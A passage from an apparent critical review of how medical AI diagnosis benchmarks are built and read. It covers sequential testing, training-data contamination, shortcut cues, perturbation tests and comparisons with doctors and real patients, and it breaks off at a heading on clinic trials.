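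These doctors work in the right specialty, unlike most of those in Microsoft's preprint, but the test setup was poor. They read machine-translated notes in an unfamiliar program. They ordered scans freely, as is normal where scans are cheap and quick, but the benchmark used American prices to calculate their spending. One doctor missed 26 percent of the dangerous conditions and another missed 50 percent, so another group of four doctors could have had a very different average.

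Qwen3.8-27B may also have had a small advantage, because it rewrote the patients' histories and Wu and colleagues adjusted the grading rubric using diagnoses it had written. The rewriting probably didn't matter much, since all ten models scored about the same when they saw only the opening information. The effect of the rubric is harder to rule out.

### Whether the ranking changes

A model can fail a sequential test because it ordered the wrong tests or because it misread the right ones. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues gave each model the same patients in two other ways, once with only the opening information and once with the entire record. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the model achieved when it had to choose for itself:

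share achieved = (sequential score − opening score) / (full-record score − opening score)

A model that scores 2 with the opening information, 4 with the full record and 3 in the sequential test has achieved half of the gain possible from the full record. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74 percent of its possible gain, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 64 percent and Gemma-4-31B 27 percent.

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the best models when given the full record, but came fifth and seventh out of ten when they had to request the findings. A hospital that compared these models using full cases could therefore choose one that reads a finished record well but is poor at deciding which findings to request.

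The exact ranking of the models is less certain, because most models' scores were too close to their neighbours' to separate statistically. Besides the choice of tests, the two formats differed in how much reasoning they allowed. With the full record, the models had to answer at once after at most two sentences of reasoning, while in the sequential test they could reason before every request. The models also had difficulty with more than choosing tests, since in 45 percent of the failed sequential episodes the same model also failed when given the full record.

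### Asking when the diagnosis is known

*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also released in November, isolates the asking in a different way, by telling the model the final diagnosis and having it recover the evidence. If topic 5 were one of its cases, the model would know from the start that the woman had a pulmonary embolism, and would have to ask for the calf findings, the D-dimer and the scan.

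The benchmark has 510 published case reports, which an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, divided into 5,911 events such as a scan or a change of treatment. The tested model has 15 turns. After each request, GPT-4.1 mini returns at most one matching event, or replies that none is available. Four models completed the same 225 cases:

| Model | Events recovered | Turns used | Turns with nothing available |
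|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.5% | 11.3 | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.1% | 10.3 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 11.9 | 34.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.7% | 9.9 | 35.1% |

The first three are nearly tied. GPT-4.1 mini came last even though it also answered the requests, partly because it tended to stop early. All four models requested tissue results in about three-quarters or more of the cases that had them, but requested a physical examination in only 25 to 42 percent. That would be a bad habit in a doctor, since an examination is quick and inexpensive, but a model that can already give the diagnosis has less reason to request one.

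Wang and colleagues also score the order of the requests. Suppose a report goes from history to examination, blood test, scan and treatment, and the model asks for the examination, scan, blood test and treatment. The longest sequence in the right order, allowing gaps, has three of the five categories, such as examination, scan and treatment. Ignoring the benchmark's category weights, the score is 3/5, or 0.60. The actual scores ranged from 0.47 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.56 for Kimi. But the reference is the order of the article, which may differ from the order of events. Two people checked two of the cases in full, and both found mistakes in how the benchmark had recorded the article's order.

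The most useful comparison is with a fixed checklist of requests, which was the same for every patient regardless of the diagnosis or the replies. On 16 cases, with the number of turns matched, Kimi recovered 21 percentage points more of the events than the checklist did, and Gemini 16 points more. Claude's lead of 10 points and GPT-4.1 mini's lead of 2 points could be due to chance. A checklist would be easy to add to any sequential test, and a model that can't clearly beat one may not be adapting its questions to the patient at all.

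## Memorised cases, shortcuts and small changes of wording

A model can also score well without adapting to the patient if it remembers the case, or if something besides the medical facts gives the answer away. This can't be detected from the score alone, so researchers change something that shouldn't matter to a good diagnostician, such as the date of the case or the wording of an option, and measure how far the score falls.

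### How test cases get into training data

Companies train language models on large collections of web pages, articles and books, and many test cases come from the same sources. Yang and colleagues built their 1,089 cases from reports in the open access section of PubMed Central, which anyone can download in bulk. If a model was trained on that archive, its training data may include the patient's history, test results and diagnosis in a single document. Exam questions also spread as websites copy them. A paywall like the NEJM's helps only partly, because other sites and later articles may repeat the diagnosis.

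Researchers call this contamination. Its effect on a score is

inflation = share of cases remembered × gain in accuracy on those cases

If a model remembers 20 percent of the cases and would otherwise have solved 60 percent of those, perfect memory adds 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points, to its score. MedCaseReasoning rewrote its cases, but rewriting doesn't necessarily prevent recall, since an unusual combination of findings can identify a patient even in new words.

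A model with a search tool can also find an answer it never memorised. The research database that CaBot searches contains some of the NEJM cases, so Buckley and colleagues blocked CaBot from retrieving the case it was working on.

### Older cases against newer ones

Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date after which they added no more text to a model's main training data. A case that first appeared later can't have been in that data, so a model that relies on memory should do worse on newer cases.

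Buckley and colleagues made this comparison for CPC-Bench and found similar performance on newer cases, which they say reduces the concern about leaks. I agree, but the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. They give o3's cutoff as May 31, 2024, and the conferences in their benchmark end in February 2025. At the benchmark's average of about three diagnostic cases a month, only about 28 of the 377 cases would be new to o3. An accuracy of 75 percent on 28 cases has a margin of error of 16 points.

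Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *LiveMedBench*, using many more cases. They collected 2,756 cases posted in online medical communities since January 2023, and graded the models' advice with rubrics based on verified physicians' replies. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases posted after their cutoff than on the full set, by at most about 4 points. Yan and colleagues say this confirms "pervasive data contamination risks".

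In one way their method understates the problem. The full set includes the new cases, so if w is the share of cases that are new,

full score − new score = (1 − w) × (old score − new score)

With half the cases new, a fall of 4 points would mean a true gap of 8 points between old and new.

But the gap may have causes other than memory. The models' sets of new cases overlap heavily, so if recent cases happen to be harder, nearly all the models will do worse on them, which makes the count of 32 out of 38 weaker evidence than it appears. Medicine also changes, and a model may fail on a new case because it doesn't know the latest guideline.

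To test whether outdated knowledge lowered scores on newer cases, Yan and colleagues let six models look up medical sources for cases from January 2026. Without the sources, Qwen3-14B scored 15.5 percent on the full set and 8.7 percent on the January cases. With them, its score on the January cases rose to 15.5 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent on the full set and 36.8 percent on the January cases, which rose to only 37.2 percent with the sources. Outdated knowledge could therefore explain all of Qwen3-14B's drop, but looking things up might also have raised its score on the older cases.

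A better design compares two models with different cutoffs on the same cases. In this invented example, model A's training data ends in December 2023 and model B's in December 2024:

| | Cases from 2024 | Cases from 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Model B | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

Model A was trained on neither year's cases, so its fall of 5 points suggests that the 2025 cases were harder. Model B fell by 6 points more, and this difference is a better estimate than its whole fall of what it gained from 2024 training data. That gain could come from medical knowledge from that year as well as from memorised cases.

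### Looking for the memory itself

If researchers have the training data, they can search it for the test questions. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) looked for runs of eight words or word-pieces that its training examples shared with the test questions, and found an overlap of 0.12 percent for MedQA. A second check, which compared meanings rather than exact words, flagged 12 pairs across all the benchmarks, eight of which shared only stock phrases such as "a 45-year-old male presents with". The model scored 73 percent on 100 newly written questions, close to its benchmark average of 75 percent.

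The paper goes too far in saying that this last result rules out inflated scores from memorisation, because with 100 questions the margin of error is about 9 points. The searches also covered only the examples used for the model's extra medical training, and the underlying language model could have been trained on MedQA before that.

Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to test the model itself. In a completion test, the model is given the first half of a text and tries to write the rest. *MedFact* (2025) ran this test on nine models, using Chinese medical texts from a private source, and the models' continuations had little in common with the real second halves. The test detects word-for-word memory well, but a model that can't reproduce a case's text could still remember that the patient with a certain odd set of findings had Chagas disease.

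In a less literal test, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3 percent for the weakest model to 26.8 percent for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

A match doesn't prove that the model had seen the question. The MedQA question about the man who went to Cancún offers as answers lupus and the microbes that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis. Someone who had never read the question could guess from these options that it concerns a young person with a sexually transmitted infection. Nananukul and Kejriwal accept this and treat reconstruction only as a sign of familiarity.

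On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. Even if memory caused the whole difference, it would add only about 2 points to the score of a model that reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, as Qwen 3.7 Plus did. Without the answer options, the difference was 14.5 points, which would add about 4 points to the score. These upper limits cover only the familiarity that the test can detect, but they suggest that memorised questions account for a small part of today's exam scores.

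### Diagnoses from forty words

A model can also do suspiciously well on cases it has never seen. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* tested GPT-5 on 50 NEJM conferences published from 2025 onward, after the model's training cutoff. GPT-5 saw only the beginning of each, extended by ten tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. PrecepTron, the paper's automatic grader, scored the answers.

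Given at most 50 tokens per case (about 40 words, compared with about 1,080 in the usual case presentation), GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten in 42 percent of cases. The right diagnosis was among the first three in only 14 percent of cases and in first place in 12 percent, which is six cases. With so few cases, the true rate for first place could be anywhere from about 6 to 24 percent. These figures may be a little too high if a case counted as solved when GPT-5 succeeded at any of the five lengths.

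In one case, GPT-5 was given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". Its top-ranked diagnosis was anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, in which antibodies attack the brain, and it suggested an ovarian tumour as the cause. The woman did have this disease, along with a germ-cell tumour. The text mentions no symptoms, so the model can only have relied on her age and sex and on the kinds of patients who appear in such reports.

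That sense is very valuable in this test. The odds between two diseases in a journal are

odds in the journal = odds in the hospital × how much more often the journal publishes the first disease

Suppose appendicitis is 1,000 times as common as this encephalitis among young women in hospital, but each case of the encephalitis is 10,000 times as likely to be published as an NEJM case conference. The encephalitis would then appear in the journal ten times as often as appendicitis. A doctor who applied those odds on a hospital ward would almost always be wrong.

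In other cases GPT-5 had real clues. Given 30 tokens about a 53-year-old man with a failing heart and a bulge at its tip, it listed an old heart attack first and Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, second. The patient had Chagas disease, which is known for causing such bulges. Both diagnoses were ordinary medical inferences, and their order was sensible.

Lenient scoring also contributed, most obviously when GPT-5 was tested on four of the Landmark cases, whose rubric also rewards reasoning. GPT-5 earned at least 80 percent of the points on all four within 50 tokens, but in three of them its list of three diagnoses didn't include the correct disease. For one patient, a 63-year-old woman with worsening fatigue, it reasonably suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression, but she had pernicious anaemia, which comes from a lack of vitamin B12.

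The three explanations are hard to separate with 50 cases, but the size of the drop in score when the list is cut from ten diagnoses to three suggests that long lists and knowledge of what journals publish account for much of the 42 percent. Researchers could test this by giving models equally long descriptions of ordinary hospital patients. If a model still suggested anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis for every 19-year-old woman, it would be relying more on what the journal publishes than on medical knowledge.

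Doctors also use first impressions and base rates. An emergency doctor who hears that a woman is breathless 20 days after an operation will, and should, think of a clot in the lung before hearing about her calf. The danger is that a model can earn full marks for its first guess without showing that it would revise it if a scan found pneumonia. The researchers suggest giving credit for such revisions as a case unfolds.

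### Diagnosis by counting words

If early clues are often enough, a very simple program might do well on exam questions, and Jia and colleagues built one. GPT-4o first picks five findings from the question. The program then looks up how often each possible diagnosis appears in a huge collection of text, and how often it appears within 1,000 tokens of each finding. It gives each diagnosis the score

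score = C(d) × [C(d, x₁) / C(d)] × [C(d, x₂) / C(d)] × …

where C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis appears and C(d, x₁) the number of times it appears near the first finding. The first term favours common diagnoses, and the others favour those that people often mention together with the patient's findings.

For topic 5, suppose "pulmonary embolism" appears 100,000 times in the collection, 2,000 of them near "calf pain" and 10,000 near "D-dimer". Its score is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 200. If "pneumonia" appears a million times, 500 of them near "calf pain" and 3,000 near "D-dimer", its score is 1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.003, or 1.5. The program would therefore select pulmonary embolism without any information about how clots form or travel.

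This method correctly answered 46.7 percent of 719 MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis from five options, where guessing would get 20 percent. OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text, got 44.1 percent. With a different collection of text, the method scored 44.5 percent, compared with 47.0 percent for Meta's older LLaMA 65B.

The similar scores don't show that the language models were counting too. If they were, they should have solved mostly the same questions as the program. OLMo and the program were both right on 24.8 percent of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6 percent expected if their successes were unrelated. Neither language model was among the best when Jia and colleagues ran the test, and current models score about 95 percent on MedQA, far more than this kind of counting achieves. The method is most useful as a baseline. If it solves almost half of a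 benchmark, high scores on that half are weak evidence of anything more sophisticated than counting.

Some cues are in the wording of the questions. Jia and colleagues cite a study by Griot and colleagues, who wrote an exam about an organ that doesn't exist. Language models got 64 percent of the questions right, while physicians got 27 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. Nobody can know the anatomy of an invented organ, so the models must have used hints in the wording.

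### What the options give away

A benchmark's developers can look for such hints with a program that never reads the question. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses one that always picks the option most often correct in its training questions. If the program beats chance, the options contain clues to the answer. The paper also describes a control that pairs each question with the options of a different question. A model that uses the question should then do no better than chance. In DiagnosisArena, choosing the longest option would solve the case of the man with the ulcer.

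Even recent models score much lower when the answer options are removed altogether. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that twelve models averaged 82.3 percent with options and 50.9 percent without them. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a fall from 76.9 to 57.0 percent for seven models. On one dermatology set, the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 79 to 25 percent.

As with DiagnosisArena, lucky guesses explain only some of the difference. Guessing among four options would raise 50.9 percent to 63 percent, not 82, so the models must also have recognised right answers or ruled out wrong ones, as doctors taking an exam do. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a question such as "which of the following is associated with this condition?" can have several good answers without the options.

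### Replacing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced only the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. A model that works out the diagnosis and finds it missing should choose the new option.

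All six models did worse. These are the results for three of them (the published text and table give conflicting figures for the others):

| Model | Original questions | Correct answer replaced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 points |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a lower score on the altered version suggests that the models match patterns. The scores of the two models trained to reason step by step fell the least, which fits this explanation.

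But the new question isn't always equivalent. If topic 5 offered pneumonia, heart failure, a collapsed lung and "none of the other answers", a careful doctor would suspect an embolism but be unable to exclude pneumonia. The doctor might reasonably choose pneumonia if asked for the most likely answer listed. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 questions, which suggests that such problems are common.

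The wording of the new option matters too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 arithmetic problems in which the last of five options was always correct. GPT-3.5 got 32 percent right when that option was "None of the above" and 17 percent when it was "Something else". GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but the result shows that this kind of test partly measures how the wording of an option affects a model's answers.

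*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the replacement with 17 models and three sets of questions. The hardest set came from JAMA's Clinical Challenges, which are based on real cases. When the correct answer was removed and three wrong ones remained, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in about half of these cases, and GPT-4o in about 30 percent. Several open models chose it less often than chance. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found that scores fell substantially when no listed answer was correct.

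These results are worse than DeepSeek-R1's, although GPT-5.2 is the newer model. The JAMA cases are harder than exam questions and may have a defensible second choice more often. If a third of them had one, as in the MedQA sample, even an excellent doctor might choose "None of the Above" only two-thirds of the time. That would explain some of GPT-5.2's failures, but probably not all.

When Guo and colleagues changed the option to "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25 percent of the cases, and when they used "I need assistance", it did so in 20 percent. They interpret this as a lack of humility, which it may be, but the three phrases don't mean the same thing. If a model diagnoses an embolism with high confidence and embolism isn't listed, "I don't know" would be the wrong answer.

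The same study found that each additional wrong option lowers accuracy, and concluded that the extra options confuse models. Some of the drop occurs because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options. On MedQA, a small Qwen model lost 14 points when the number of options rose from two to three, and another 7 when it rose to four. A model that could answer 16 percent of the questions and guessed the rest would lose exactly that much. On the JAMA cases, a much larger Qwen model lost 10 points and then 7. Guessing would account for a second loss of only 5, so the extra options may really have confused that model.

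### Changing the words or changing the patient

A test can also leave the question format alone and edit the vignette. The result means little unless the testers decide beforehand whether the edit should change the diagnosis. These are some possible edits to topic 5:

| Edit | What a good diagnostician should do |
|---|---|
| Add that she has mild psoriasis | Nothing |
| Mention the sore calf before the breathlessness | Nothing |
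| Rephrase "short of breath" as "dyspnoeic" | Nothing |
| Change her age from 56 to 26 | Keep embolism first, with slightly less confidence |
| Remove the sentence about the clean wound | Consider infection a little more |
| Remove the operation and the two weeks in bed | Become much less sure of an embolism |
| Make the D-dimer normal | Look harder for another explanation |

Edits to age, sex or ethnicity need the most care. A model would be wrong to change its diagnosis for the woman in topic 5 because of her ethnicity alone. But if the 19-year-old with encephalitis became a 79-year-old man, the model would have to drop the ovarian tumour from its answer.

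A model that never changed its answer would pass every test in the top three rows, so a fair test also needs edits that should change the answer. The MedQA question about the three-month-old girl with a heart murmur provides a natural pair of versions, because its writers later added a sentence about muscle spasms. That sentence should make a model more likely to choose the missing piece of chromosome 22.

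Accuracy can also hide the effect of an edit. If rephrasing 100 cases turns 12 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 24 answers have changed. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since models often give different answers to identical text. The testers should therefore run the original twice and subtract:

effect of the edit ≈ share of answers that change after the edit − share that change on a simple rerun

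If 24 percent of answers change after rephrasing and 15 percent change on a rerun, the new wording accounts for about 9 points.

Guo and colleagues cite a study in which paraphrasing common benchmark questions significantly lowered the scores of 34 language models. The drop could reflect contamination as well as fragile reasoning, because a paraphrase makes a memorised question harder to recognise. Running the same test on cases from after the training cutoff would help distinguish the two.

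Removing normal findings from a case should lower a model's accuracy slightly. Such findings can hint at what the doctors suspected, but they are also evidence. In topic 5, the clean wound makes an infection less likely, so a doctor who didn't know about it should be less confident in an embolism. No fall in accuracy would therefore have been a bad sign. Buckley and colleagues found that removing normal findings in CPC-Bench lowered the accuracy of the models' first diagnosis by only 2 to 3 percentage points, or roughly 8 to 11 of the 377 cases, which is too little for either the hints or the evidence to have mattered much.

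Newer models also seem less sensitive to the kind of question they face. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that four leading models from 2025 each scored above 95 percent on Japan's medical licensing exam. Difficult, clinical and image-based questions still lowered their scores, but much less than they had for earlier models. The study compared different questions rather than rewordings of the same question, so it is only indirect evidence about wording. Size alone doesn't solve the problem of missing answers, however. In several of the model families that Guo and colleagues tested, larger models were better at finding the correct answer, but there was a wider gap between their ability to find it and their ability to notice when it was missing.

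## Comparisons with doctors and results on real patients

Memorised cases and hints in the wording can raise a model's score, so a score of 80 percent means little on its own. Researchers often compare it with the scores of doctors who worked on the same cases. But a doctor's score depends on the test conditions as much as a model's does, and neither score measures whether patients do better when someone uses the model.

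### What a fair comparison needs

A researcher comparing a model with a doctor on topic 5, the case of the breathless woman, should give both the same information. The doctor should regularly see patients like her, have enough time, and be free to look things up, as doctors do at work. The graders shouldn't know which answer came from the model.

These conditions can change the result a lot. In Microsoft's sequential test, physicians who could use references did much better than those who couldn't. Giving doctors and models the same text isn't entirely fair to the doctors, since a doctor in the room could press on the woman's calf and see how hard she was breathing.

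The choice of doctors also matters. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* discusses whether the baseline should be average or expert physicians, generalists or specialists. The right baseline depends on what the model is for. A tool for family doctors should be compared with family doctors, while one that patients would use instead of seeing a lung specialist should be compared with lung specialists.

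Many studies do not meet these conditions. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 83 studies. The review found no detectable difference between AI and physicians overall, though AI did worse than expert physicians. The reviewers judged 76 percent of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

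### Twenty doctors and 302 conferences

Google's *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature* published in 2025, describes one of the larger comparisons. Twenty American specialists in internal medicine worked through 302 of the NEJM conferences, with two doctors on each case. Each first listed up to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other references, while the other could also use a Google language model with extra medical training.

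Without help, the doctors listed the correct diagnosis in about a third of cases (the paper gives both 33.6 and 36.1 percent). This rose to 44.4 percent with search and 51.7 percent with the model. The model alone reached 59.1 percent, so the doctors who used it would have done better by copying its list.

The paper's headline result is that the model outscored unaided doctors by more than 25 percentage points. Its lead of about 15 points over doctors with search is a fairer measure, because few doctors would face such a case without looking anything up. The instructions also favoured the model, which had to give at least ten diagnoses, while the doctors could stop at three. List length doesn't explain the whole lead, though, since the model's first diagnosis was correct in 29 percent of cases, more than the doctors achieved under any condition.

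Almost half of the cases came from other fields, such as neurology and paediatrics, where a specialist would probably have done better, but the doctors could see scans and tables of test results that the model didn't receive. The study is good evidence that a model can help generalists more than a search engine does with very hard written cases. It can't show how much the model would help with ordinary patients, who rarely have diseases this unusual.

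### Doctors with access to GPT-4

In the best-known trial of this kind, giving doctors access to a model made little difference. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use their usual references, either alone or with GPT-4. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, which came from the 1994 comparison of four diagnostic programs. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

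The graders, who didn't know which group an answer came from, gave points for plausible diagnoses, for findings for and against each one, for the final diagnosis and for the next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent.

This trial meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, but its result doesn't necessarily mean that the doctors ignored a better diagnostician. GPT-4's 92 percent is a score on an answer form, where a blank box earned zero, rather than a rate of correct diagnoses. The doctors had roughly nine minutes per case, a limit that didn't affect GPT-4. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's instructions over several rounds, while the doctors received no training, and 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot at most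 once before. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it, but with only six cases, the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial's interval rules out a large benefit to doctors from using GPT-4, but not a modest one. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the review notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

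Later trials were more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that, among 92 physicians answering questions about how to manage five written cases, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for students without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of students with a model did so, and none of those without one did. The 68 students presumably had more to gain than Goh's doctors because they knew less, so a model's benefit depends heavily on who uses it and on which cases.

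### Real patients in a Boston emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, went beyond written cases. An earlier section described the perfect scores for reasoning in its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Most of the paper's experiments used teaching cases and compared OpenAI's o1-preview with doctors from older studies, including the 50 in Goh's trial. On Goh's six cases, o1-preview scored 20 points higher than doctors with ordinary references, but the difference was not statistically significant.

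In its final version, the emergency experiment used 76 randomly selected patients whom one Boston hospital had admitted to a general ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 and two specialists in internal medicine each read the patient's record as it stood at three points and gave up to five diagnoses each time. Two other specialists had established the final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits. They graded the lists on the Bond scale and counted a 4 or 5 as correct.

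| | Triage by a nurse | Emergency doctor's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

These results are more convincing than a score on the conferences, because nobody picked the patients for being puzzling or tidied up their notes. In Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, described the main conclusion as "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department." The differences were significant at the first two points, but at admission o1 was right about only two more patients than Physician 1.

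However, the notes included other people's conclusions. The preprint lists a "presumptive diagnosis" among the triage data, the emergency doctor's medical decision-making at the second point, and the admitting doctor's assessment and plan at the third. If the woman in topic 5 had been one of the patients, the notes at admission might already have included "probable pulmonary embolism". The later scores therefore partly measure how well a reader picks up a colleague's diagnosis. The triage score is the best test of diagnosis of the three, and o1's lead over Physician 1 was also largest at triage.

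The researchers took unusual care to hide the source of each answer, using software to expand abbreviations and turn every answer into a plain ranked list. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6 percent of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2 percent. If both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed on 16.4 percent and was right about 93 percent of the time. The other grader rarely guessed and did little better than chance. The first grader could therefore probably recognise some of the lists, although Brodeur's team considers the blinding successful. Those lists were too few to account for all of o1's lead unless that grader was very biased.

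The weakest part of the comparison is its baseline of two doctors. Neither was an emergency specialist, and their scores differed by 5 to 9 points. Another pair could have scored much closer to o1 or further below it. All the patients were ill enough to need a hospital bed, so the study can't show whether o1 would suggest a dangerous disease in people who could safely go home.

Other researchers raised further objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that writing a second opinion, which was the task, is different from making decisions about a patient in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper doesn't analyse which patients o1 got wrong. At triage it missed about 25 of the 76, and those errors would matter much more if they involved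 the patients in most danger.

### A company's test of its own system

By contrast, the comparison by Nkansah and colleagues, published in September 2026, used invented patients and a commercial product, Doctorina. Six of the nine researchers list the company that makes Doctorina as their affiliation. The product combines several OpenAI models that question a patient and then recommend a diagnosis, tests and treatment.

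Outside clinicians wrote 150 cases in Polish, choosing diseases in proportion to how often Poland's health service had treated them in 2024. This avoids the rare diseases that dominate the conferences. Each consultation began with a sentence or two about the problem, and the doctor or model then questioned a simulated patient. Eight doctors practising or training in family or internal medicine each took 30 cases in a single session of about six hours, or around 12 minutes per case. They could not look anything up.

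The table gives two measures. The stricter one requires the main diagnosis to match the reference. The more lenient one also accepts a main diagnosis that appears on the reference list of reasonable alternatives.

| | Matches the reference | Matches the reference or an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
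| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% |

Doctorina led the doctors by 25 points on the strict measure but by 12 on the lenient one. About two-thirds of the doctors' apparent misses were diagnoses that the case reviewers had accepted as reasonable. The doctors ranked last on the strict measure and fourth on the lenient one, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini, so their rank depends on how much weight the reader gives to the single diagnosis the case writer had in mind.

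The reviewers could see whether an answer came from a doctor or from Doctorina, which is a serious weakness when they are rating the quality of a treatment plan. The researchers also chose the main analysis afterwards. The original plan named a second main measure, accuracy within the first three diagnoses, but the review form didn't record it. The researchers reported the Doctorina run with fewer technical failures as the main result, but this choice mattered little, since the other eligible run led the doctors by 23.7 points.

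The simulated patient may also have given Doctorina a small advantage, since both the patient and the part of Doctorina that acts as the doctor were OpenAI's o3. A model may be good at asking questions that another copy of itself answers fully. This can't be the whole explanation, because models from three other companies also beat the doctors on the strict measure.

The study suggests that current models are at least competitive with doctors working quickly, by text and without references. Doctorina's lead over individual doctors ranged from 7 to 47 points, so its average lead depends heavily on which eight doctors took part. The study provides little evidence that Doctorina is better than the strongest general models. Its lead over Kimi K3 was 3.3 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 10.0, and the general models received only a one-sentence instruction to act as a doctor.

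### When patients describe their own symptoms

In all of these studies, a doctor or a program decided what to do with the model's answer. Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they see anyone, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in written scenarios, including a pulmonary embolism. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home.

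When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent. The control group had no assigned model, and most of them searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so at most 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

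The transcripts show two points of failure. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 percent of conversations, down from 95 percent when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. A person with a clot in the lung, for example, might type "I'm out of breath" without mentioning a recent operation. Second, people often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the model had suggested it. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so choosing among them was hard.

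Some failures came from the model's answers. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it named one relevant condition, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when working alone, they had more chances to be right. The participants also weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might generate questions about recent operations without prompting, which would recover some of the missing information. But the study shows that a model can score far higher on a complete vignette than a person who relies on it.

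Bean and colleagues also checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while the people using it scored below 20 percent. They then replaced the people with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, much more often than real people, and their results didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard.

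This second result is especially relevant to sequential tests, nearly all of which use a simulated patient or a record that answers every valid question. However, the comparison covers only ten scenarios for each model, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The study also can't show whether better models help people more, because it tested only three, and all of them scored above 90 percent at naming conditions when working alone.

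### Trials in working clinics

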